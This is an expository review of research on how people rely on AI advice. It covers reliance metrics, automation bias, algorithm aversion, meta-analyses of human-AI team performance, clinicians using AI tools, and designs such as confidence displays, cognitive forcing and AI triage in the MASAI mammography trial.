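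The size of that shortfall depends on how well the ideal decision-maker could have done. When almost every case is unique, researchers cannot observe how often the AI is right in identical cases. Guo and colleagues' main analysis therefore treats the observed answers as predictable from the case. In the insurance example, this would mean assuming that someone could always tell which party was right, which would raise the benchmark from 820 to 900. This assumption counts unforeseeable errors as failures of discrimination. Guo and colleagues report that their conclusions held under a more cautious estimate, which groups similar cases together.

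In the last experiment, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some participants saw the AI's prediction from the start, while others made their own prediction first. The original analysis found no clear difference in performance. In the reanalysis, participants who predicted first had a lower reliance loss, meaning that how often they followed the AI was closer to the right amount. Their discrimination loss was slightly higher, so they were no better at choosing when to follow it.

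Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their framework covers only a choice between the person's answer and the AI's. It does not cover a doctor who estimates a risk at 20%, sees the AI's estimate of 40%, and settles on 30%. The framework also does not separate discrimination loss caused by misjudging the AI from discrimination loss caused by misjudging oneself.

### Twenty-two studies without an agreed measure

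Raees and Papangelis's 2026 review included only experiments that measured appropriate reliance through people's behavior, which left 22 of 729 search results. Sixteen of these reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported over-reliance, and only eight reported under-reliance. Ten used relative AI reliance (RAIR) and nine used relative self-reliance (RSR). Others reported how often people agreed with the AI or switched their answers, which does not show whether the advice was worth following.

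The studies also divide the outcomes in different ways. Ten used the usual definition, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view. Another ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and two used Cabitza and colleagues' "dominance" view, which is based on whether the AI's influence on the person was beneficial or detrimental.

Suppose a doctor misses a bleed, an AI tool correctly flags it, and she changes her mind. This is appropriate reliance in the traditional view, correct AI reliance in Schemmer and colleagues' view, and "beneficial over-reliance" in the dominance view. The first two views use "over-reliance" only for mistakes. If the doctor and the tool both miss the bleed and she keeps her answer, this is over-reliance in the traditional view, but Schemmer and colleagues exclude the case. Two studies whose participants behave identically could therefore report different rates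 of over-reliance.

In 20 of the 22 studies, people were asked to decide before seeing the advice, at least in some conditions. Researchers need these initial decisions to calculate RAIR and RSR, but asking for them may change the behaviour being measured, as the reanalysis of the re-arrest experiment suggests. A hospital that shows the flags immediately should not assume that its doctors would have the same ratios.

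### Why trust questionnaires are a poor guide

Many researchers also ask people how much they trust the AI. This is easier than recording people's first decisions and finding the correct answers, but a trust score describes a person's attitude to the whole system. Appropriate reliance depends on which advice the person follows. The insurance officer and her colleague could give identical answers on a trust questionnaire and follow the AI equally often, even though she gets 60 more claims right.

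In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported more willingness to rely on the AI followed its recommendations more often. The correlation was 0.425, so the questionnaire accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the AI. But it predicted whether people agreed with the AI, not whether they were right to. If a person cannot tell good advice from bad, agreeing more often raises RAIR and lowers RSR by the same amount. Participants who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to report less reliance, so a low questionnaire score may come from someone who checks the advice carefully.

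People can also change their reliance without changing their trust. In the hotel review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, RAIR was 39% among participants who saw explanations and 30% among those who did not, a difference that was only just significant. Average trust was almost identical in the two groups, at 4.40 and 4.45 on a seven-point scale.

*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) describes a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system helped users judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. Mehrotra and colleagues found no single definition of appropriate trust in the literature, and note that researchers often confuse it with appropriate reliance. A study that claims to have improved "appropriate trust" may therefore have measured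 users' attitudes, their behaviour or both.

### When the problem itself is in dispute

All the behavioural measures above need a correct answer for each case. Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that calibrating trust is useful for "small-world" problems, where people know the options, the possible outcomes and what they want. In a "large-world" problem, some of these are unknown or still open, and asking only whether to trust the AI can distract from harder questions.

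In one hypothetical case, a hiker reaches a fork in heavy fog as a storm approaches. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker follows it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. She relied on correct advice, but she might have done better to wait, turn back or ask someone more experienced. Deciding whether to follow the tool was only one way to deal with her uncertainty, and a measure of her reliance would not account for the others.

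Benk and Sokol apply this criticism to Guo and colleagues, whose ideal decision-maker needs known payoffs and probabilities. They think the framework works only when someone has already defined the problem. They add that an AI can change what its user wants during a decision, which changes the standard for judging its advice.

Guo and colleagues could answer part of this objection. They score decisions by their payoff, so they could give the hiker more points for arriving unhurt than for arriving early. The imaginary CT tool from earlier, with 18 correct flags and 98 false ones, shows how the scoring can change the right decision. Suppose the doctor cannot tell the flags apart and must act on all or none of them. If a false alarm loses one point and a missed bleed loses ten, ignoring the flags loses 180 points and following them loses 98, so she should follow them. If a missed bleed loses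 only three points, ignoring the flags loses 54, so she should ignore them. Her appropriate reliance level drops from 100% to zero when a missed bleed counts for less than about 5.4 false alarms.

The hospital cannot determine which ratio to use from the tool's test results, but the doctors may not need to agree on one. If some think a missed bleed is ten times as bad and others think it is 50 times as bad, they should all follow the flags. Their disagreement affects how much they should rely on the tool only if some put the ratio below 5.4 and others put it above.

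The objection is stronger when people also disagree about which options to consider. Suppose a scan confirms a bleed in a frail patient, and a tool accurately predicts her chance of surviving surgery. Whether to operate also depends on what kind of life she would accept afterwards, and she may work that out only by talking to her doctor. If they discuss only the prediction, they may never consider treatment without surgery. The doctor's RAIR and RSR for survival predictions could be perfect even if they missed this option.

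Experimenters can hide this difficulty by choosing a narrower question with a known answer. Participants in the re-arrest experiment had to predict re-arrests, which could be checked against official records. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant must weigh more than the risk of re-arrest. The experiment can show how well people use advice about that risk, but not whether they would make good decisions about release. Benk and Sokol believe that many researchers make this substitution without noticing.

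Benk and Sokol propose that AI systems also help people choose a strategy and work out their goals and options, but they report no experiment in which such help improved decisions, and they admit that it would be hard to evaluate. Few people would call the hiker's decision a success after her injury, even if she had made it carefully. Benk and Sokol also accept calibration for well-specified problems, so their objection doesn't rule out using the measures for questions such as whether a scan shows fresh blood.

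Language models make the objection more pressing because people often ask them open questions. Raees and Papangelis point out that researchers developed the existing measures mainly for tasks with a fixed correct answer, where people either accept or reject the advice. A doctor who asks a language model how to manage a patient may adopt half of its plan and rewrite the rest, and neither RAIR nor RSR can measure this partial reliance.

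## How well do people judge when to follow AI advice?

In the 1990s, psychologists began to measure automation bias, mostly in simulated cockpits. They distinguished two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because an automated aid did not report it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong directive or warning from the aid without checking it, or despite other information that contradicts it.

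### Students and pilots with an unreliable aid

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students. Each student used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press the right button when a gauge entered its red zone or the plane passed a marked point. Half of the students had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. It was right about 88 of 100 events, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong recommendation on another six. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map never were.

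Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directives, and almost a quarter of them followed all six. Yet they underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. They could have caught every error by looking at the gauges, so their task was much easier than that of a radiologist, who has no infallible instrument to consult.

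Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. But a student who always followed the aid would have got 88 right, so the students who had it did only slightly better than the aid alone.

Students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility made more omission and commission errors, with a correlation of 0.66 for commission errors. In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka found that neither working in pairs nor adding the word "Verify" to each directive made a measurable difference. Teaching students about the two kinds of error reduced the average number of wrong directives they followed from 3.84 to 2.59, but did not reduce omissions. This may be because trained students remember to check when they see a directive, but have nothing to prompt them when one is missing.

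Professional pilots can also follow automated advice when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested airline pilots in a flight simulator. Nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although their other instruments showed no sign of a fire.

### Why people stop checking

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, review research on automation bias and on complacency, which is poor monitoring of an automated system. They explain both mainly by how people divide their attention. A person with several tasks gives less attention to the one the machine is handling. Because the machine usually works, nothing bad happens, and she learns to check even less. Divided attention also explains how she can look at a gauge that contradicts the aid and still follow the aid, since she may not take in what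 the gauge shows.

According to Parasuraman and Manzey, complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it. Their account implies that people may be worst at catching the errors of the most reliable systems, because they seldom have a reason to check.

A more reliable aid can be safer even if its user catches a smaller share of its errors. Suppose an aid fails to announce six of 100 events and its user misses 40% of those six, or 2.4 events on average. If a better aid fails to announce only one event, she will miss at most one, even if she has stopped watching. She will score worse in an experiment that measures only how often she catches the aid's errors, although she misses fewer events overall.

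### Algorithm aversion and appreciation

Other experiments found that people follow algorithms too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found in *Algorithm Aversion* that people often chose a human forecaster over a statistical algorithm, particularly after watching the algorithm make forecasts. They did so even when they had seen it outperform the human, because they lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up, cites a survey of 240 firms, many of which did not use algorithms for forecasting. The firms that did made fewer forecasting errors, although they may have differed in other ways too.

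*Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) summarises a review by Burton and colleagues that lists five causes of algorithm aversion. People have false expectations of algorithms, feel they lack control, find that the advice does not fit how they think, have no incentive to use it, or have a different idea of what a rational decision is. False expectations may explain how people react to an algorithm's errors. Someone who expects a colleague to be wrong sometimes and an algorithm to be always right will learn more from the algorithm's first mistake than from the colleague's.

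Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite preference, which they called algorithm appreciation. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) describes it as being more willing to follow the same advice from an algorithm than from a person, often with little idea of how the algorithm works.

Part of the difference is that Dietvorst and colleagues let people watch the algorithm make mistakes. The task matters too. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) cites a finding by Castelo and colleagues that aversion is greater for subjective tasks, which seem to need human insight. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) offers a more general explanation, based on a meta-analysis (a statistical combination) of more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. As MIT's *How we really judge AI* reports, people prefer AI when they think both that it is more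 capable than humans and that the decision does not need to be personalised. If either condition fails, they prefer a human. For example, people tend to prefer AI for predicting a product's sales, according to MIT Sloan.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from about 76,000 participants and found that consumers were, on average, mildly averse to AI. The aversion varied with the domain and with what the experimenters called the AI. They argue that it is changing rapidly and often results from how researchers study it.

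These findings are about whose advice people prefer, and they are compatible with automation bias. Skitka's students underrated their aid but still followed its wrong directives because they were busy. Similarly, a hospital's doctors could vote against buying a CT tool and then accept most of its flags on a busy night shift.

### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest test of whether people gain from AI in the way designers hope. It covers 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and people with the AI. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving input from the AI.

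The experiments measured performance in different ways, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' *g*:

*g* = *J* × (average with AI − average of the baseline) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much scores vary within the groups, and *J* is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples. Suppose doctors get 70% of scans right on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If doctors with AI get 75% right, *g* is about 0.5. The same five-point gain would give a *g* of about 1 if the standard deviation were 5 points, so readers need to know the standard deviation to convert *g* into a gain in accuracy.

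| Person with AI, compared with | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of person and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The better, where the person was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better, in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

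AI usually helped people, but an organisation that cared only about measured performance would have done better, on average, to use either the person or the AI alone, provided it knew beforehand which was better. When people were better than the AI, combining the two did on average beat people working alone. The combination may also have beaten the better of the two in creation tasks, such as writing or making images, but only 34 comparisons involved these tasks, and their average effect was not clearly different from zero.

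Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with two tasks from one set of experiments, which used the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate on both tasks. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, they were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. When they classified images of birds, they were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI, which was better than either alone.

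A rough calculation, which assumes that people and the AI made errors independently, shows that people used the advice much better for the bird images than for the hotel reviews. Exactly one of the two, the person or the AI, would be right about 48 of every 100 hotel reviews, and in about 69% of those cases it would be the AI. People's final answers were right for 69% of all reviews, so they must have been right in only about 60% of the cases where exactly one was right initially. They would have done better to follow the AI every time. For the birds, exactly one would be right about 36 of every 100 images. People must have ended up with the right answer in about 86% of these, far more often than if they had always followed the AI or always kept their own answer.

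Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust their own judgement. This is plausible, since a person who is barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews has little basis for checking the AI's answer. But Vaccaro and colleagues did not test this, and the pattern could also arise because a person may have little to add when the AI is much better, yet can still lower accuracy by overriding its correct answers. Guo and colleagues found that even an ideal decision-maker would have little to add in a different hotel review task.

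The results behind these averages also vary widely. Almost 98% of the variation in the comparison with the better party came from real differences between results rather than chance, and the factors Vaccaro and colleagues examined explain only part of it. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), they found no overall effect when they included only studies from 2022 and 2023. They also found signs that journals favour studies in which AI helps people, so +0.64 may be too high. Average accuracy also doesn't measure how serious each mistake is.

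### Later evidence with generative AI

Only a small part of this evidence concerned generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, looked at generative AI alone and found nearly the same pattern in 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35). The second figure shrinks to −0.20 without eight unusual experiments. AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the figures may contain undetected errors.

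The second figure also rests on only 171 comparisons, because few experimenters had tested the AI by itself. Without that test, an experiment can show that an assistant is useful, but not whether a person using it does better than the assistant alone. The AI outperformed people mainly in decision tasks, while the two did about equally well in creation tasks. In the experiments that allowed the comparison, people gained more from AI when it was better than they were, but they could still have done worse than the AI alone.

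The experiments gave people little chance to learn when to follow AI advice, so they do not show that people are unable to judge it. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. In a typical study, participants judged about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback on whether they were right. Only ten papers included conditions that told participants the correct answer after each case. The average *g*, comparing the human–AI combination with the better of the human or the AI alone, was 0.12 with this feedback and −0.17 without it. Neither figure was clearly different from zero, and no study had compared the same task with and without feedback.

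Doctors have years of practice, but they may not get good feedback. A radiologist who sends a patient home may never learn that she missed a bleed, and many of the scans she sees don't test her judgment or the tool's.

### Radiologists

Wrong AI advice can mislead even very experienced radiologists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists believed that an AI system had suggested a rating for each image, but the experimenters had prepared the suggestions and made 12 of them wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were right in 20% of cases, moderately experienced ones in 25% and very experienced ones in 46%, though the very experienced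 group had only five members.

For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave professional radiologists chest X-rays and asked how likely various diseases were, sometimes with an AI's estimates and sometimes with the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but its estimates did not improve their diagnoses on average. The clinical history did improve them. The AI's estimates led to better diagnoses when the AI was confident and worse ones when it was uncertain.

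Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reader who combines all the evidence correctly. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own impression. They also treated its estimate as independent of that impression, although both came from the same image. Suppose a doctor sees a faint shadow and thinks pneumonia is likely, and the AI then reports a high probability because of the same shadow. She should become only slightly more confident, since she has already counted the shadow once. Telling her to trust the AI more would correct the first error but could make the second worse. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid such errors, a hospital should usually give a case to the AI alone or a radiologist alone, rather than to a radiologist with AI advice.

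*Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a review of 23 studies, reports more encouraging results. With AI, clinicians found 79% of cancers, up from 66% without it, and correctly cleared 87% of patients who did not have cancer, up from 82%. For 1,000 patients of whom 100 had cancer, this would mean 13 more cancers found and 45 fewer false alarms. But the review reports that the overall difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, and these figures do not compare clinicians using AI with AI alone.

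### Doctors with language models

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Doctors who could use GPT-4, a language model from 2023, had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those who had only their usual resources. The difference could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors with usual resources, but the experimenters had written its prompts carefully, while the doctors had to work out their own.

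In a 2025 trial, Goh and colleagues tested 92 doctors on how to manage patients, where there is often no single right answer. Access to GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 percentage points, and the assisted doctors did about as well as GPT-4 alone. The two trials' results may differ because a doctor who already favours one diagnosis may not accept a different one from a model, but may readily add a test she had forgotten to her plan. Neither trial tested this explanation.

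*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. The doctors could consult a model's advice or ignore it. For one group, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of six cases. That group scored 73%, while the group that saw only correct advice scored 85%, so general training in AI did not fully protect the doctors from faulty advice.

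### Lay people with language models

Lay people have less knowledge for checking a model's advice, and they may not know what information to give it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave descriptions of medical situations to 1,298 people in the UK and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some could use one of three language models from 2024, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

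When the experimenters gave the models the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases and chose the right kind of care in 56%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in under 35% of cases and chose the right care in under 45%, no better than the control group.

Participants' failure to follow good advice explains only part of this gap. They often left out details that the model needed, so it gave them worse advice than it had given the experimenters. In other conversations, the model mentioned a relevant condition, but the participant did not include it in the final answer. When a model lists several possibilities, the user has to choose among them, which is the task she is least able to do.

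These results show why a model's score alone is a poor predictor of how well its users will do. They are not estimates for the systems of late 2026, because newer models may ask better questions and make fewer mistakes.

### Loss of skill

A person who relies on AI for long enough may also become worse at the task, and then less able to notice the AI's errors. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this decline in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Four centres in Poland had introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The researchers compared only examinations done without the software, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%)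 and 145 of 648 after (22.4%).

The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the drop. They may have grown used to waiting for the software's marks and searched less actively without them. If so, the drop could reflect changed habits rather than lost ability, and might reverse quickly.

But the study was observational, and something else may have changed between the two periods. The patients examined without the software afterwards may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. One result suggests that deskilling does not fully explain the decline. In the later period, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also less than the 28.4% they had found without it earlier. Six months of data from four centres are not enough to establish whether the software caused deskilling. A stronger study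 would randomly assign doctors to work with or without the software for a long time, and then test them all without it.

There is little other direct evidence on doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?* looked for studies of reliance on AI, AI-assisted diagnosis, and unassisted performance after exposure to AI, but appraised only nine primary studies in total.

Researchers have better evidence about people who are still learning. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. Students who could use GPT-4 while practising mathematics did 48% better on the practice problems than students without it, but 17% worse in a later exam without AI. A version of the tool that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. A trainee radiologist who sees the software's marks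 on every scan from her first day could have a similar problem, although mathematics lessons are weak evidence about how doctors learn to read scans.

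## What, apart from explanations, improves the use of AI advice?

The experiment with Turkish students suggests that the way a system offers help can matter even when the underlying model stays the same. Designers have tried showing how confident the AI is, making people think before they see its advice, adding a second adviser, and replacing the recommendation with evidence. They have also used the AI to set how much human attention a case gets.

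### Showing the AI's confidence

A confidence display puts a probability next to each prediction. The probability is calibrated if it matches how often such predictions come true. For example, it should rain on about 80% of the days with an 80% forecast. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, give the example of a model that forecasts a 90% chance of rain when it rains on only 70% of such days. Modern neural networks are often overconfident in this way.

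Developers can correct the probabilities by comparing them with known outcomes. To measure the remaining error, they sort the predictions into groups of similar confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *n*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here *n*ₘ is the number of cases in group *m* and *n* is the total. For Nizri and colleagues' rain forecasts, the correction reduced this error from 8.9 to 0.8 percentage points and hardly changed the forecasts' accuracy. A calibrated display can still be uninformative. If 20 of 1,000 head scans show a bleed, a tool that reports a 2% probability for every scan is perfectly calibrated but useless to the doctor.

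Nizri and colleagues tested whether calibration changes what people do. They showed each of 150 people forecasts for 20 days and asked how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. Another 175 people, playing loan officers, rated each application, saw the predicted chance of repayment and could then revise their rating. Calibrating the probabilities barely changed how closely people's ratings followed them.

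The researchers then adjusted the displayed numbers using prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people decide under risk. People tend to treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. In the standard formula, a displayed probability *p* feels like

w(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 0.71, an earlier estimate for Americans, 90% feels like 79% and 5% feels like 11%. The adjustment corrects for this by displaying, for example, 90% when the real chance is about 80%. Adjusting the calibrated probabilities this way made people's ratings follow the predictions significantly more closely in both tasks, though their reported trust did not change.

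People can follow predictions more closely without making better decisions. The people planning outdoor activities had only the forecast, so the experiment could not show whether they would have spotted a bad one. The adjustment also makes the displayed probabilities inaccurate again. A loan officer who keeps records will find that only about 80% of applicants shown as 90% likely to repay do so, and may start to trust the number less.

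Confidence scores can also fail when people disagree with the AI, which is when they need the scores most. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran a quiz tournament for 23 experienced players, whose AI teammates used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On some questions, each team agreed on an answer before seeing suggestions from two AI teammates. One team, asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine, chose nitrogen. One AI teammate then suggested carbon with 93% confidence, and the other suggested nitrogen, the correct answer, with 87%. The team kept its answer. In general, when the players and the AI disagreed, going by the confidence scores was little better than guessing. A developer should therefore test a confidence display on the cases where users disagree with the tool, as well as on all cases together.

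### Thinking before seeing the advice

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) argues that people rarely analyse each AI suggestion and instead follow or ignore it based on a general impression of the AI's competence. Cognitive forcing functions interrupt this habit at the moment of decision. Doctors already use some, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs.

Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with one that had less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the standard designs, its suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing designs, participants had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds, or make a first decision alone.

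When the AI was wrong, participants using a standard design chose its wrong ingredient 64% of the time and the right one 8% of the time. With forcing, they chose the wrong one 48% of the time and the right one 27% of the time, and the three forcing designs did not differ significantly. People without AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time on the same questions, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice.

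Forcing did not improve results overall. Participants found the right ingredient in 56% of meals with the standard designs and 57% with forcing. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, and forcing raised success on those by 19 points. The averages therefore imply that forcing lowered success on the other three quarters, from roughly 72% to 67%.

People also found the forcing designs more complex. When asked whether they would like to use the system frequently, they rated the standard designs 3.78 out of 5 and the forcing designs 3.62, a difference that could be due to chance. More worryingly, participants who liked and trusted their system less tended to do better when it was wrong. A hospital that chose its software by user satisfaction might therefore pick the design that protects patients least.

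Buçinca and colleagues also measured how much participants enjoy effortful thinking. Among those who enjoy it more, forcing raised the share who chose both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement despite wrong advice from 2% to 11%. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, an increase that could be due to chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient to remove, so the benefit differed only when they also had to choose the best replacement.

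### Adding a second opinion

A second adviser who disagrees with the AI gives the decision-maker a reason to reconsider. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked 428 people whether movie reviews were positive or negative. Everyone saw an AI's predictions, which were right for 15 of the 20 reviews, and some also saw another person's judgement.

Second opinions made people less likely to follow wrong advice but more likely to reject correct advice. People's accuracy did not change significantly, although they took longer and felt more confident when they were right. A further experiment with 516 people gave similar results whether the second opinion supposedly came from a person or another AI. Lu and colleagues think the main problem was that second opinions often contradicted the AI when it was right.

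Some of these second opinions were poor. In one group, they agreed with the AI on only about six of the 20 reviews. The AI was wrong on only five reviews, so where the second opinions disagreed with it, they could have been right at most five times. Even if they were right on all six reviews where they agreed, their best possible score was about 11 out of 20, barely better than guessing. But the same trade-off appeared when the second opinions agreed with the AI about 77% of the time.

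In a third experiment, people could request a second opinion. Those who did so at least once followed wrong advice less often without rejecting correct advice more often, but only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. Because these people chose to ask, they may have differed from the rest in other ways. Among everyone who had the option, the earlier trade-off between following wrong advice and rejecting correct advice remained.

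A second opinion can also support the decision-maker's own mistake. In the quiz tournament, when one AI teammate agreed with a team's wrong first answer, the team failed to adopt a correct suggestion 64.5% of the time.

### Giving evidence instead of a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI", in which decision aids help people test their own hypotheses. A doctor who suspects a bleed would see the evidence for and against it, and could then ask for the evidence for and against a calcium deposit too. Because the aid wouldn't recommend a diagnosis, she would have more reason to compare the possibilities. Miller accepts that recommendations may still be best for large numbers of decisions.

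Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea with a measure called the weight of evidence. For a hypothesis *h* and a feature *x*, it is

woe(*h* | *x*) = log [P(*x* | *h*) / P(*x* | not *h*)]

Suppose a bright patch appears on 60% of scans with a bleed and 15% of scans without one. The patch's weight is log 4, which is positive, so it supports a bleed. A negative weight would be evidence against a bleed. The system adds up the weights of all the features. Le and colleagues' version treats the features as independent, so when two features carry the same information, it counts that information twice.

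In the study, 302 lay people judged whether 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. The model's predictions were wrong for half of the houses. Two of the three groups never saw these predictions, so for them the table shows how often their answers happened to match the model's or differ from them.

| What participants saw | Same answer as a wrong prediction | Different answer from a correct prediction |
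|---|---|---|
| The prediction and its evidence | 73.9% | 17.8% |
| Only the evidence for the unnamed prediction | 54.2% | 41.3% |
| Evidence for and against each price | 53.3% | 24.4% |

People who saw evidence for every price also gave better probability judgements than the other groups and needed no more time. But the model's evidence could mislead them. For one house, it pointed to a medium price, and everyone who saw it chose medium although the right answer was high.

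The result depends on how often the AI is wrong. At the rates in the table, replacing the recommendation with evidence for every price prevents about 21 wrong agreements per 100 wrong predictions and adds about seven wrong departures per 100 correct ones. If the AI were wrong in only 10 of 100 cases, the change would prevent about two errors and add about six. Assuming people behaved the same way with a better AI, the evidence display could reduce errors overall only if the AI were wrong in more than about 24% of cases. Many clinical tools are wrong less often than that.

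### Dividing the work

The designs above have a person weigh the AI's output on every case. A hospital can also use AI to decide which cases need more human attention. The Swedish MASAI trial tested this for mammograms, which two radiologists normally read. Software scored each examination from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists detect cancers, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

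Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table combines counts from Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* with percentages from Epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026). An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a clear result and before the next screening.

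| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it cleared. The radiologists had 44% less reading to do, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

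Newspapers reported 12% fewer interval cancers, but this difference of 11 women could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that AI support was not worse than normal reading by more than a set margin, and it succeeded.

The rise in sensitivity is also hard to interpret. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared during the two-year follow-up. This suggests that most of the extra cancers would not have appeared in that time if screening had missed them. Some may have been dangerous cancers caught early, and others may never have caused harm. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel notes that most were small, invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which it takes as a sign of benefit. Only longer follow-up can show how many women the extra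 detection helped.

MASAI does not show how much of the improvement came from sorting the examinations and how much from helping radiologists read them. The trial also used one AI system, one type of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists, according to The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*. A radiologist still read every examination, and Gommers said the study does not support replacing health professionals with AI.

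Sorting also has a drawback, because a cancer with a low score gets only one reader. In a retrospective comparison of two software versions, the older one, which MASAI used, gave the top score to 87.1% of cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. Both gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers, so the update did not direct more second readings to the cancers that screening had missed.

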